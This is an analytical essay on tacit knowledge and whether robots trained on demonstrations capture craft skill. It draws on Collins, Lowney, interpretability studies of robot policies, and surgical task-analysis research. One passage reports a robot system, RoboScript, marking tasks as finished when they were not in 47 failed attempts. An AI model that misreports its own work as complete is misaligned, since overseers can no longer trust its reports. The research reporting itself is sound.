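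Other people contribute to a breadmaker's loaf before the user starts. The manual for a Morphy Richards breadmaker explains that home economists created its recipes specifically for that machine, and that the recipes may not work in similar ones. The user has to measure accurately and add the ingredients in the listed order. Any fruit and nuts go in when the machine beeps, because the kneading blade would chop them up if they were added earlier. The University of Kentucky's *Getting the Most from Your Bread Machine* also mentions special mixes, and gives advice on adapting a family's favourite recipes to suit the machine.

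Pressing a bread machine's button for a dark crust is mimeomorphic, but deciding to press it is polimorphic because it depends on who will eat the bread. Collins says the decision would stop being polimorphic only if the machine offered no choice, chose at random or worked through a fixed sequence.

Collins and Ribeiro conclude that designing the bread machine meant "fitting a social prosthesis into a rearranged world". The machine works because people make up for what it can't do, much as the body adjusts to an artificial leg. Collins calls this "repair", and says that people usually do it without noticing. To make the repairs visible, he imagines giving the machine to a tribe in the Amazon jungle. The tribe would need electricity, packaged ingredients, someone who could read the instructions and someone who could mend the machine, and would also have to learn what the loaf was for.

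Collins and Ribeiro deny that the designers made any of the baker's tacit knowledge explicit. In his 2010 book, Collins concedes that the phrase "twisting stretch" made one piece of relational knowledge explicit, perhaps because he had worked out that category by then. A person would still need somatic knowledge to carry out the movement, but the engineers could build a mechanism to do it instead. Nonaka and Takeuchi may therefore be right about the twist, but if Collins is correct, they were wrong to treat it as the baker's whole skill.

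Mondaca agrees that the machine lacks the baker's skill but thinks that Collins and Ribeiro's social explanation is incomplete. In her view, a baker is also guided by a direct familiarity with the surroundings, which comes from practice and which the machine doesn't have. If she is right, even kneading is less machine-like than the table suggests.

### Doubts about the original story

The evidence for the twist is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay notes that Nonaka and Takeuchi sometimes describe the problem as bread that didn't taste good and sometimes as a failure to knead correctly. Gourlay argues that kneading does not affect taste, which depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking. If taste was the problem, the team probably solved it by accident while changing other things, and then credited the twist.

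This claim is too strong, because better kneading could well have made the bread nicer to eat, especially if "tasty" included its texture. The time and speed of mixing affect how the dough develops. *Influence of processing on the technological and sensory quality of bread*, a food science review, lists mixing, along with leavening and baking, as a stage that contributes to bread's sensory properties.

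Gourlay's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. The team seems to have experimented a great deal with prototypes, but Nonaka and Takeuchi don't report what part these experiments played. Nor do they describe any comparison of loaves from the same machine with and without the twisting motion, which would have helped. The team could have been sincerely wrong about why the machine worked, just as some of the laser builders were wrong about which details mattered.

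Gourlay also questions whether the engineers needed to capture the baker's knowledge. Bakeries in 1940s Britain commonly kneaded large quantities of dough by machine. People learned to fly by turning flight into a different problem that they could solve, rather than by imitating birds. Gourlay thinks the bread-machine designers similarly turned breadmaking into a task that a particular kind of machine could do. On this account, the twist could have been a useful hint without being the secret of the baker's skill.

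### Questions to ask of a robot result

A machine can therefore do a skilled worker's job without having the worker's knowledge, either because people around it supply what it lacks or because somebody has redesigned the job to need less skill. Collins suggests that driving in traffic would be conceptually easy to automate if every car, person, dog and cat carried a responder that satellites could read, and nobody minded giving up driving for pleasure. Driverless cars arrived without these changes, but factories routinely adapt a machine's surroundings to make its job easier, for example with jigs that hold every part in the same position.

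The distinction between actions that can be copied and actions that depend on social context matters when a company says a robot has learned a trade. Suppose a robot trained on recordings of a laundry worker folds 95 shirts out of 100. Before comparing it with the worker, a reader would want to know what the experimenters standardised. They may have used only cotton shirts of one size under constant lighting, while the worker also folds silk blouses and children's pyjamas.

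If an assistant untangles the shirts, buttons them and lays each one flat in front of the robot, the assistant is doing part of the folding. A technician may also do part of the work by freeing a sleeve caught in the gripper and restarting the robot, and the reported result then depends on whether the experimenters count that attempt as a failure. They should also report how often technicians intervened, because a robot that needs help every ten minutes can't run overnight unattended.

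Finally, whether the product is acceptable depends on who judges it. An experimenter may accept any shirt folded into a rectangle of roughly the right size, whereas a laundry's customers may object to a crease across the front. Judges can also be unreasonable. Millions of households accepted what their bread machines made, but the initial reaction of Dan Leader, a bakery owner whom the Christian Science Monitor interviewed, was "Yuck". He objected to people getting bread effortlessly by pushing buttons, and a better loaf could not have answered that objection.

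Such help should count against the robot only if a human worker doesn't get it too. A master baker doesn't mill the flour or mend the oven, and a laundry worker may have colleagues who sort the clothes. Collins and Ribeiro therefore look at the contributions of people "who are not needed in the case of the master baker". The same comparison works for robots. If the worker and the robot both receive sorted shirts, the sorting can be ignored, but the work of an assistant who does up buttons only for the robot should be counted.

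### A weld, a repair and a haircut

These questions are easier to apply once the parts of a job that can be copied are separated from those that depend on social context. Skilled trades mix the two in different ways. Welding to a written standard looks mimeomorphic. The international standard ISO 5817, for example, sets limits at three quality levels for flaws such as pores and undercut, a groove melted along the edge of the weld. A welder working to one of these levels should stay within the same limits whoever the customer is. This may take great skill when the gap between the plates keeps changing, but the difficulty is physical rather than social.

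People use social judgement to write the standard's limits and to choose the level, which will usually be stricter for a pressure vessel than for a garden gate. The welder may also need it during the job. If the gap is far wider than the drawing shows, the welder has to decide whether to fill it, call the designer or send the parts back. That decision can depend on how annoyed the designer will be, which the standard doesn't cover.

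A repair that only has to be good enough for one customer leaves more to judgement. A joiner looking at a rotten window sill can fill the rot and paint over it, or cut it out and fit new timber. Filler may be right for a landlord who is replacing the windows next year but wrong for someone restoring an old house. A robot might learn to copy either repair, but choosing between them is polimorphic because it depends on the customer. A camera on the joiner's head would record the repair but not the reason for it, unless it also recorded the conversation with the customer.

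Cutting hair can be almost entirely mimeomorphic. An army barber who runs the same clippers over every recruit's head is trying to produce the same result each time, and only has to adjust for the shape of the head. A hairdresser whose client asks for "a bit off" has to work out how much that means for this person, who may, for example, have a job interview tomorrow. A machine could avoid this problem as the bread machine does, by having the client choose from six numbered lengths. Many people would be happy with that, but clients who want advice about what would suit them would have to decide for themselves.

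### Could enough examples cover every context?

An engineer might reply that context is just more data. Suppose a company records 10,000 window repairs, along with everything the customers said. Repairing a window well enough then becomes a long list of situations, each paired with what a joiner did. A machine can copy any entry on the list, so the polimorphic action has become a large set of mimeomorphic ones. To use behaviour cloning, the engineer only has to include the context in the observation.

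Collins's reply draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that rules do not contain the rules for their own application. Collins gives the example "do not walk too close to others in the street". To follow this rule, a person has to know what counts as too close, which varies with the circumstances. A further rule could specify how it varies, but the person would then need another rule for recognising which circumstances apply. Because each rule needs another, nobody can write out the whole list. A set of recorded cases has a similar problem, because it doesn't include an instruction for deciding which of them the next case resembles.

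He also argues that people's social knowledge gradually goes out of date if they live apart from their group for long. A set of recordings starts to go out of date in the same way when the company stops collecting them. Designers can still replace a polimorphic action with a limited menu of mimeomorphic ones, as the makers of the bread machine did, but Collins thinks this changes the activity and, to some extent, the society around it.

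The argument about rules works better against rulebooks than against neural networks. A trained network doesn't need an instruction for matching a new case to an old one, because training has already shaped how it responds to cases it hasn't seen. It may still respond in ways that the community would find wrong, but researchers can measure how often it does.

In 2010, Collins wrote that, barring an unforeseeable breakthrough, no spell-checker would ever check his manuscript as a competent human editor could, because words are sometimes "rightly speeled wrong". Language models can now recognise that joke and leave the misspelling alone. They learned this largely from huge amounts of text, which is close to what the engineer proposes. Collins could say that this was the breakthrough he had allowed for, but their success still counts against the idea that examples can never teach a machine when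 to depart from the usual behaviour.

Spelling may be an unusually favourable case, since most of what an editor needs to get the joke is on the page. A joiner may know from something a neighbour said last week that a customer is short of money, and may never mention it on camera. Another 10,000 recordings from the same camera would not capture that information. Collecting it would mean recording much more of the joiner's life than the repairs, and continuing to record as prices and tastes changed.

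## Whether a machine that performs a skill has captured the knowledge behind it

A company that trains a robot on thousands of a joiner's window repairs might say that it has captured the joiner's knowledge. This could mean that the robot's repairs are as good as the joiner's, that the knowledge is now somewhere inside the robot, or that people can now read, teach and correct that knowledge. The first claim can be true without the last, because a robot could repair windows well even if nobody could learn anything about joinery by examining it.

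### Four senses of "explicable"

Collins identified four meanings of making tacit knowledge explicit, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* lists as elaboration, transformation, mechanisation and explanation. He says he put them together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel", and would have preferred a simple theory showing why there are four and not three or five.

Elaboration means giving longer instructions. A recipe that says "knead the dough" becomes more explicit if it adds "for ten minutes, until it springs back when you press it". Transformation means putting the instructions into a form that somebody can use. Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026) gives the example of translating a foreign text. A joiner does something similar by turning a list of dimensions into a full-size paper template. Mechanisation means building a machine that does the task, and explanation means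 finding out scientifically why the method works.

People can achieve one of these without the others. Smiths could tell an apprentice to heat a blade until it glowed cherry red and then plunge it into water, centuries before metallurgists could explain why this hardened the steel. So when someone says that a robot has made a skill explicit, we should ask which of the four they mean.

### Collins's argument from working machines

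Collins believes that bodily skill is explicable in principle, and his main argument for this relies on mechanisation. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A skilled body is a physical system, so kneading dough or balancing a bicycle is a chain of physical causes.
2. If a machine can do the same task, then another chain of causes is also enough to do it.
3. Nobody would build a machine unless they could use or interpret it, so the machine's workings are in a form that means something to people.
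4. Putting a process into a form that people can interpret is a way of making it explicit.
5. A machine that does a bodily task therefore makes the knowledge behind it explicit. The knowledge must have been explicable all along, and only human limitations hid this.

Collins did not include the claim about why people build machines in his 2010 book. He added it in his reply to Lowney, who had pointed out that building a machine merely turns one physical arrangement into another. The argument needs this claim because an apprentice who learns a skill by watching also creates a second chain of causes that is enough to do the task, but nobody would say that this makes the skill explicit.

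Lowney sets out two reasons why Collins extends the argument to neural networks. Training a network resembles operant conditioning, the use of rewards and punishments to shape an animal's behaviour, and Collins considers this process fully deterministic. A network can also run on an ordinary digital computer, which breaks its complex processing into a sequence of simple steps that somebody could in principle print out.

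Collins thinks that machines and animals do things without having knowledge, because they don't share people's social and intentional life. On his view, a welding robot could make a welder's skill explicit for us while knowing nothing about welding.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins blurs the distinction between knowledge and what knowledge can be about. A person can know about the physics of a leaning bicycle, but that physics may not be what the rider knows. If so, a working machine shows that people can specify the task, but not necessarily that they have specified the rider's knowledge. The article traces the problem to Collins defining the explicit by "strings" rather than by people's use of words and signs. Collins counts almost any physical object as a string, so his standard for explicitness is easy to meet.

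### Lowney's reply

Lowney argues that a machine could perform a skill perfectly while the knowledge behind it stayed tacit. He compares neural networks to Polanyi's account of skill, in which a person relies on clues while focusing on the whole they form. His example is a portrait of the campaigner Ida B. Wells made up of many smaller photographs. Anyone who looks closely at one of the photographs loses sight of Wells. A neural network also combines many inputs, through "hidden layers" of intermediate calculations, and no single input has the meaning of the output.

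People and neural networks also learn in similar ways. A martial arts student may follow instructions for months before suddenly getting the power of the hips into a punch. Lowney compares this to backpropagation, the procedure that traces a network's errors back through its layers and adjusts the connections. In both cases, the learner acquires something the instructor never supplied directly.

People who try to describe the trained network have to use concepts that don't quite fit it. They propose a rule, find exceptions and patch the rule, and Lowney expects this to continue indefinitely. He therefore concludes that a network can reproduce a skill without making it explicit.

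Lowney also answers Collins's two reasons for treating networks as explicable. He says that conditioning only makes a response more likely, and that a dog that has learned to sit still has to decide whether to stay put when a rabbit runs past. He argues that the printout of simple steps would omit what the steps achieve, just as a complete physical description of a steam engine would not show whether the engine was working or broken.

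The steam engine comparison is a good answer to the printout objection, since nobody could learn to plaster from a list of several billion multiplications. But Lowney follows Polanyi in holding that even a sieve can't be reduced to its physics, and if that is true, irreducibility doesn't distinguish a trained network from a robot arm that follows a program anyone can read. Lowney also concedes that current AI only mimics tacit knowing, since no machine yet "dwells in" its clues the way a carpenter feels the wood through the plane.

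Collins and Lowney both accept that bodies and machines obey physical laws, and both deny that today's machines know anything in the full sense. Lowney says he doesn't need to settle whether a machine can model every bodily skill. Their dispute is about whether a machine's makers can interpret it. Collins wrote that no one would build a machine unless they could "use/interpret it", but using a machine and interpreting it are different abilities. An engineer who programs a bicycle robot with Polanyi's formula can do both. But one who trains a policy by behaviour cloning chooses the data and the loss without ever writing down how hard to grip, and so may be able to use the policy without being able to interpret it.

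Collins could reply that he only claimed the knowledge could be explained in principle. That is a fair defence, but it makes his conclusion much less useful to a factory, which can't train apprentices with an explanation nobody has found yet. Experiments are needed to show how much people can learn from examining a trained policy.

### Reading the inside of a robot policy

These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that the basic obstacle is interpreting activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a vision-language-action model produces. Almost all the numbers are non-zero at almost every moment, and no single number stands for anything a person could name, such as the gripper holding a black bowl.

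One way around this is a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a known quantity from the model's activations. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to four models and scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The probes recovered the position of the robot's hand with scores of 0.81 to 1.00, but did much worse at predicting its next movement. This result is of limited use for extracting a skill, because instruments can already measure the position of a hand.

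Buurmeijer and colleagues then used the probes for steering, which means altering a policy's activations while it runs to change what the robot does. In one task, a real robot had to pick up a mug of coffee, and if it gripped the rim, one of its fingers went into the coffee. The normal policy, a model called π0.5, took the mug by the handle in 14% of 50 attempts. Asking for the handle in the instruction raised the figure to 46%, and steering raised it to 74%. When the robot had to pick up either a banana or a metal fork for a blender, steering raised the share of safe choices from 52% to 100%, again over 50 attempts. The robot did not have to use the blender.

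These are large improvements, but the probes needed examples labelled by someone who knew that handle and rim were worth distinguishing. A probe can therefore find a distinction that people already make, but not a cue that a worker relies on but has never noticed.

A sparse autoencoder might find such a clue, because it doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few "features" out of a stock of thousands. Researchers then look at what the robot was doing when a feature was active. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, sampled 120 features from π0.5 and another model, OpenVLA, and could interpret 95. One was active during pinch grasps of thin objects such as plate edges and towels, and about half as active during wider grasps of cans and blocks.

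Another feature was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to pick up. When Swann and colleagues turned this feature up in a simulator, the robot went to the object and hovered there without grasping it. Turning up a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. This shows that the features affected behaviour, though the tests covered only three tasks each. Many other features that looked just as clear had weak or unpredictable effects.

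Most of the features also had little to do with general skill. Depending on the model and its training data, Swann and colleagues classified 89% to 99.6% of them as memorised, meaning tied to particular recorded episodes or scenes. These figures are rough, because the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled features per dataset and sometimes mistook rare general features for memorised ones. The comparison between datasets is more informative. The memorised share for π0.5 was about 97% after training on 130 simulated tasks and 89% after training on 1,545 real-world tasks, which suggests that varied demonstrations lead to more general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses similar measures but divides the general features into reactive ones, which describe the current situation, and predictive ones. This distinction could help in studying manual skill, much of which involves anticipating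 what a material will do.

Even a feature with a clear name may combine things that a craftsman would separate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt to apply these techniques to large robot models. Häon and colleagues increased the activity of neurons associated with particular words and compared ten runs of a real robot arm under each condition. "Slow" and "low" changed the arm's movements, while "fast" and "high" had little effect. They warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the meaning of a neuron can shift between models and tasks.

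A network can also contain information that has little influence on what the robot does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told the robot policy π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 when asked to do it. Yet a probe could distinguish types of instruction from the network's activations with over 99% accuracy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in GR00T N1.7, where how the model represented direction words did not match what caused its actions. So finding that a policy registers the sound of a cut, for example, would not show that it uses the sound.

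Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while a simulated robot viewed a different scene and had a different instruction. The robot followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, though the figure was a little over half for two other models. They then repeated the test on a real arm after moving the original object by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, and sometimes closed its gripper on nothing.

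Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions in space, not a general idea of the task. The transplant is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. They overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, so the material they inserted may already have contained most of the decision about where to go. Without the transplant, the real arm did go to the moved object.

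The evidence so far only partly supports Collins. Researchers can find stages of a task inside a policy, such as approaching, grasping and carrying, but a bystander could have named those without examining the network. Neither Swann and colleagues nor Buurmeijer and colleagues extracted anything that would help a person do the task better. Lowney would probably expect this to continue, but it is too early to say that he is right, since people have been steering these models for little more than a year. *RoboIRS* (2026) already uses steering to restore the performance of finished policies when a task changes in ways they were not trained for.

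### Four tests of capture

A manufacturer can learn a lot about a robot without deciding whether it knows anything. The four tests below compare the robot with a worker, using a bricklayer as the example.

| Test of capture | Example from bricklaying |
|---|---|
| The machine matches the worker in the recorded conditions | With the same bricks, mortar and weather as in the recordings, its wall is as straight as the bricklayer's |
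| It copes with the variation the worker copes with | It still builds a good wall when the bricks are wet or the mortar is stiffening in the sun |
| It notices and repairs its own errors | It finds that a brick is sitting too high, and taps it down or lays it again before the mortar sets |
| It lets the skill be passed on | A new bricklayer, or an engineer with a different robot, can learn from it how to build the wall |

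A robot needs to cope only with the variation that a skilled worker can handle. Bricklayers stop work in a hard frost, so a robot that also stops has not failed. The robot must also notice and repair its own errors. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses a policy's activations to detect when the policy is failing. A robot with this kind of monitor could pass, but only if it then corrects the mistake without a technician.

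Passing on a skill is the hardest of these to define. An engineer can copy a policy to a thousand identical robots in an afternoon, which no master bricklayer can do with an apprentice. But the copy may be useless to a robot with a different hand, and a person can't install it at all. Requiring a written explanation would also be unfair, since bricklayers who can't explain their skill still teach it by demonstrating it and correcting their apprentices' work. A robot would meet this criterion if people could learn from it in the same way.

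Robot experiments mostly report success rates, and a high success rate is mainly evidence about the recorded conditions. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a robot may need to do well in those conditions. A diffusion policy is a network that starts from random movements and refines them in steps until they resemble a demonstrator's. The researchers trained one to pick up a cup, using a single demonstration at each of 30 positions. When they put the cup between those positions, the arm almost exactly repeated one of the recorded movements instead of working out an intermediate one. It did the same when they showed it a picture of a cat or a dog.

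He and colleagues then replaced the network's movement generation with a lookup table, which finds the recorded image most like the current one and replays the movement recorded with it. On fairly small datasets, this performed as well as the diffusion policy in about a 300th of the computing time. They think that much larger datasets may produce real generalisation. Still, the lookup table is awkward for Collins, because anyone can see which recording it is replaying, but the recording contains no explanation of how to pick up a cup.

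A model that performs a task well can fail after a change that a bricklayer would hardly notice, such as a pallet of bricks sitting a few centimetres to the left. Grant and colleagues note that several models succeed in over 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. They cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which, after the objects were moved slightly, OpenVLA and an older model, π0, never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of attempts.

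Experimenters can make success rates more informative by varying the conditions as much as they vary in a worker's day, and by reporting how often the robot made a mistake and recovered. The results still would not show how well the robot could pass the skill on, because two robots that build equally straight walls may differ completely in what an apprentice could learn from them.

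## Know-how that workers could explain but usually do not

A bricklayer who explains to an apprentice how to build a wall will leave things out, even when trying to be complete. Some of the missing information is relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but do not. Researchers have used cognitive task analysis to measure such gaps in surgery, where an omission can injure someone. An analyst takes an expert through a task stage by stage, sometimes with a film of the expert at work, and asks what they look at, what they decide and what could go wrong. The researchers then compare the answers with what the expert said unprompted.

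### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, in which the surgeon guides a flexible camera through the bowel. The researchers asked the surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They later interviewed the same surgeons to compile a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, then checked what each had said while teaching against that list.

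| Share of the list that each surgeon described | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting any mention of what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps, counting only explanations of how to do them | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation, meaning that after years of practice the surgeons no longer had conscious access to what they were doing. But a surgeon put everything on the list into words once an analyst asked, so the omissions look relational. The list also leaves out anything none of the three surgeons could put into words. One decision on it is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The surgeons could name that decision, but the list gives no figure for the force, and a trainee still has to learn the limit by feel.

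Some of the omissions may not matter. The list starts with getting the patient's consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon might reasonably not mention to a junior doctor. The percentages are also rough because they come from three surgeons in one department and a single analyst.

Three experts who taught the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, according to *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). They explained how to do an action only 13% of the time. In interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. Even with a trained interviewer, a typical expert left out about a third of the steps, which is a good reason to interview several experts.

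Workers may explain a procedure more fully when they have their tools in front of them. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged stretch of artery. Four surgeons who described it from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five others had surgical instruments and visual aids in front of them, and those who used these heavily described the steps more completely.

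Learners seem to benefit when teaching includes what experts usually leave out. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to a standard cricothyrotomy lesson or to one based on interviews with six experts. When the trainees then performed the operation on a model, those who had taken the interview-based lesson averaged 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others. However, the two groups had different instructors, and Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier trials of this kind did not separate the effect of fuller content from that of better course design.

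### Why a recording contains the action but not the reason

A robot could copy a step from a film even if no lecture mentioned it, but decisions are harder to film. A surgeon doing a colonoscopy has to judge whether the bowel is clean enough to examine. If it is, the surgeon carries on, and the film may look the same as if the surgeon had made no such judgment.

Behaviour cloning learns from pairs of observations and actions, but a worker's reason for an action also determines what they would have done if the observation had been different. Suppose a plasterer starts trowelling 40 minutes after applying a coat of plaster. The plasterer may be going by the clock or by how firm the plaster is. If every recording comes from the same heated room, both explanations fit the data, and a policy that learns to go by the clock will trowel too early on a cold day and spoil the wall. Recordings from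 warm and cold rooms could show which explanation is right, as long as the instruments registered something that indicates firmness.

A policy can sometimes learn a reason that nobody stated, but only from recordings that vary in the right way. Such recordings are hard to get for rare events. Campbell and colleagues note that even expert surgeons don't often perform a cricothyrotomy. A machinist might hear a particular dangerous noise once in five years, possibly with no camera running, but can warn somebody about it in one sentence.

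### Getting reasons into the record

The obvious remedy is to have people talk while they work. In DATA WORLD's interview *フィジカルAI、日本は「脳」で勝てる* (2026), Tomoyuki Izu, who runs the Japanese robot developer Attrac Lab, says he wants to train a robot's AI on craftsmen's movements together with their spoken thoughts, such as "ease off a little here". He expects this to make the robot more like an expert than a mere operative. The interview gives no test results, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

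To use such remarks, engineers have to transcribe them and match each one to the moment it refers to, which may be a second or two before the worker spoke. They can then add the words to the training loss. If zᵢ is what the worker said about moment i, one possible version is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [log π(zᵢ | oᵢ; θ) + log π(aᵢ | oᵢ, zᵢ; θ)]

The first term trains the network to predict the remark from the sensor readings, and the second trains it to predict the action from the readings and the remark together. The remark shows that the lighter stroke was deliberate, which a single recording of the movement can't show. But the network can't learn when to predict "here" if the sensors didn't record what the craftsman had just noticed.

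Narration is also incomplete. Sullivan and colleagues found that surgeons who thought aloud during a procedure still left out more than half of the decisions. Craftsmen who talk as they plane a board will probably do no better unless somebody prompts them.

Alternatively, an analyst can divide the recording into sub-steps afterwards and label each one. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* gives an example from stitching a wound. For the sub-step of moving the needle under the skin to the exit point, the labels include the goals (the right needle orientation, motion and depth) and common errors, such as driving the needle too deep. The errors are particularly useful to an engineer because a good demonstration contains few of them.

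This is slow work. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their analysis, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. At 30 hours of analysis per hour of data, covering 1% of the 10 million hours that JD.com plans to collect would take about 1,700 people a year. For surgery, the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* expects the interviews for one procedure to take three to six months, typically with more than 15 experts.

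Workers may need to explain less if the robot asks for help only when it gets stuck. *VLAbot*, by Wang, Dengxiong and colleagues, describes an assembly system that requests guidance from people when planning or carrying out a complex job. The worker then answers one specific question, which is much easier than explaining a whole trade to a camera.

### One demonstration, written down and rehearsed

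A language model can also try to work out the reasons for itself. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) describes RoboScript, a system that turns a demonstration into a document and corrects the document through practice. The language model's weights stay fixed. The model starts from a single demonstration in a simulator and writes a "task memory", which lists the objects, the stages of the job, how to grasp and place things, and lessons from past failures. An entry might read "approach the handle from the left and grasp at its midpoint". A checking program rejects fixed coordinates, because they would be useless if the object moved.

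The system first practises on the demonstrated scene until it succeeds repeatedly, then rehearses on new ones. After a failure, the model, acting as a reviewer, edits a copy of the document and the system tries again. The edit becomes permanent only if a retry succeeds. Once enough first attempts on new scenes succeed, the researchers freeze the document and test it on scenes the system has not rehearsed.

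Fang and colleagues tested RoboScript on all 50 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They ran each task ten times in plain scenes and ten times in scenes with stray objects and changed lighting, textures and table heights. Using the language model GPT-6.1-Sol, RoboScript succeeded in 83.4% of the 1,000 attempts. The best conventionally trained policy in the comparison, 4D-WAM, learned from 50 demonstrations per task and averaged 61.7%. The two were almost level in plain scenes, where RoboScript scored 83.6% and 4D-WAM 81.5%. In the changed scenes, which neither had practised on, RoboScript scored 83.2% and 4D-WAM 41.8%.

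To find out where this performance came from, Fang and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran it on ten of the tasks.

| What the system had to go on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction, demonstration and practice | 78.5% |
| Instruction and a written account of the demonstration | 69.0% |
| Instruction and the demonstration itself, shown during the task | 67.5% |
| Instruction only | 68.0% |

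The demonstration made no measurable difference without practice, but practice without a demonstration gave even worse results. When the system learned the ten tasks afresh with a demonstration, it succeeded in 86.0% of attempts. Without one, it succeeded in 56.5% and never found a working method for two of the tasks. This slightly exaggerates the value of the demonstration, because without it the system also could not check its finished work against the demonstrator's.

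The task of placing a stapler on a mat shows what practice adds. Without lessons from rehearsal, the system stopped as soon as the stapler overlapped the mat when seen from above, which failed the benchmark's check. During rehearsal, the model added a lesson about getting the whole stapler onto the mat, and success on the same scenes rose from 4 in 10 to 9 in 10. The demonstration had included a correctly placed stapler but did not indicate which features of the placement mattered.

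The system still failed in 166 of the 1,000 attempts. Fang and colleagues attribute 75 of these to faulty knowledge, where the agent followed the right stages but a stored grasp or placement did not suit the scene or the instruction. Another 52 were execution failures, such as dropped objects, and 39 were perception failures. In 47 of the 166 failures, the system marked the task as finished when it was not. The system was also slow, with a median of 6.4 minutes per attempt, most of it spent waiting for the language model.

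The documents worked in 30 of 40 attempts on a real robot with differently built arms, after software had adjusted the settings that depend on the robot. The four tasks were pressing a bell, lifting a roller, moving a playing card and stacking two bowls. This is encouraging for the test of whether a skill can be passed on, because engineers can read the document and move it to another machine. But most adults can already do these tasks, which involve rigid or jointed objects, and a program generated the benchmark's demonstrations, so there was no craftsman's knowledge to capture.

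### Fluency without practice

RoboScript achieved 68% from instructions alone, which suggests that its language model already contained a good deal of information about handling objects. The system had built its basic movements from demonstrations of all 50 tasks, but much of the information about what to do must have come from the language model's original training. This raises the question of how much of a trade somebody can learn from words.

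Collins thinks people can learn a great deal about a trade through talk. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) argues that people acquire interactional expertise, or fluency in a trade they cannot practise, by spending time among practitioners and talking with them. The main argument of *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) concerns the division of labour. Specialists on a large physics project have to coordinate their work even though none of them can do most of the others' jobs. Similarly, an electrician on a building site needs to know what a plasterer will want from a wall, but doesn't need to be able to plaster it.

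Collins explains this by saying that "language contains practice". People who do the work develop a way of talking about it, and anyone who becomes fluent in it can draw on the group's practical understanding. He thinks this fluency is enough for a technical manager to make practical judgements as good as a practitioner's. He says it is not enough for physical performance, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it.

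Collins's evidence comes partly from imitation games. A judge from some group puts written questions to a member of that group and to an outsider pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. Collins, who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, passed as one. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) discusses games in which colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. The judges did no better than chance, apparently because colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives. A language model that describes wet plaster without having touched any is in a similar position.

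If Collins is right, a model trained on enough of a trade's language could know what tradespeople worry about, which shortcuts they despise and what they would check first. The surgical studies offer some support. One surgeon's account has large gaps, but researchers fill many of them by pooling several accounts and asking questions. Something similar happens on internet forums, where thousands of joiners write about their work and beginners ask them about things that no expert would think to mention.

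Dreyfus held that nobody could understand a practice without mastering it. In *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise*, Ribeiro argues instead that different degrees of experience produce different kinds of tacit knowledge. Ribeiro compares this idea with the accounts of novices training to run a large nickel plant in Brazil. In a related critique, Ribeiro and Lima report that trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Collins and Evans reply that this is little evidence of whether longer conversations could have helped in the same way.

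Ribeiro and Lima also argue that a pretender may succeed largely because the judge can't think of revealing questions. This is a good objection to relying on such games to test language models. A plasterer who has never noticed what outsiders don't know will have trouble spotting one. A harder test would give both candidates photographs of faulty walls, ask what went wrong and what to do next, and then check whether the advice works.

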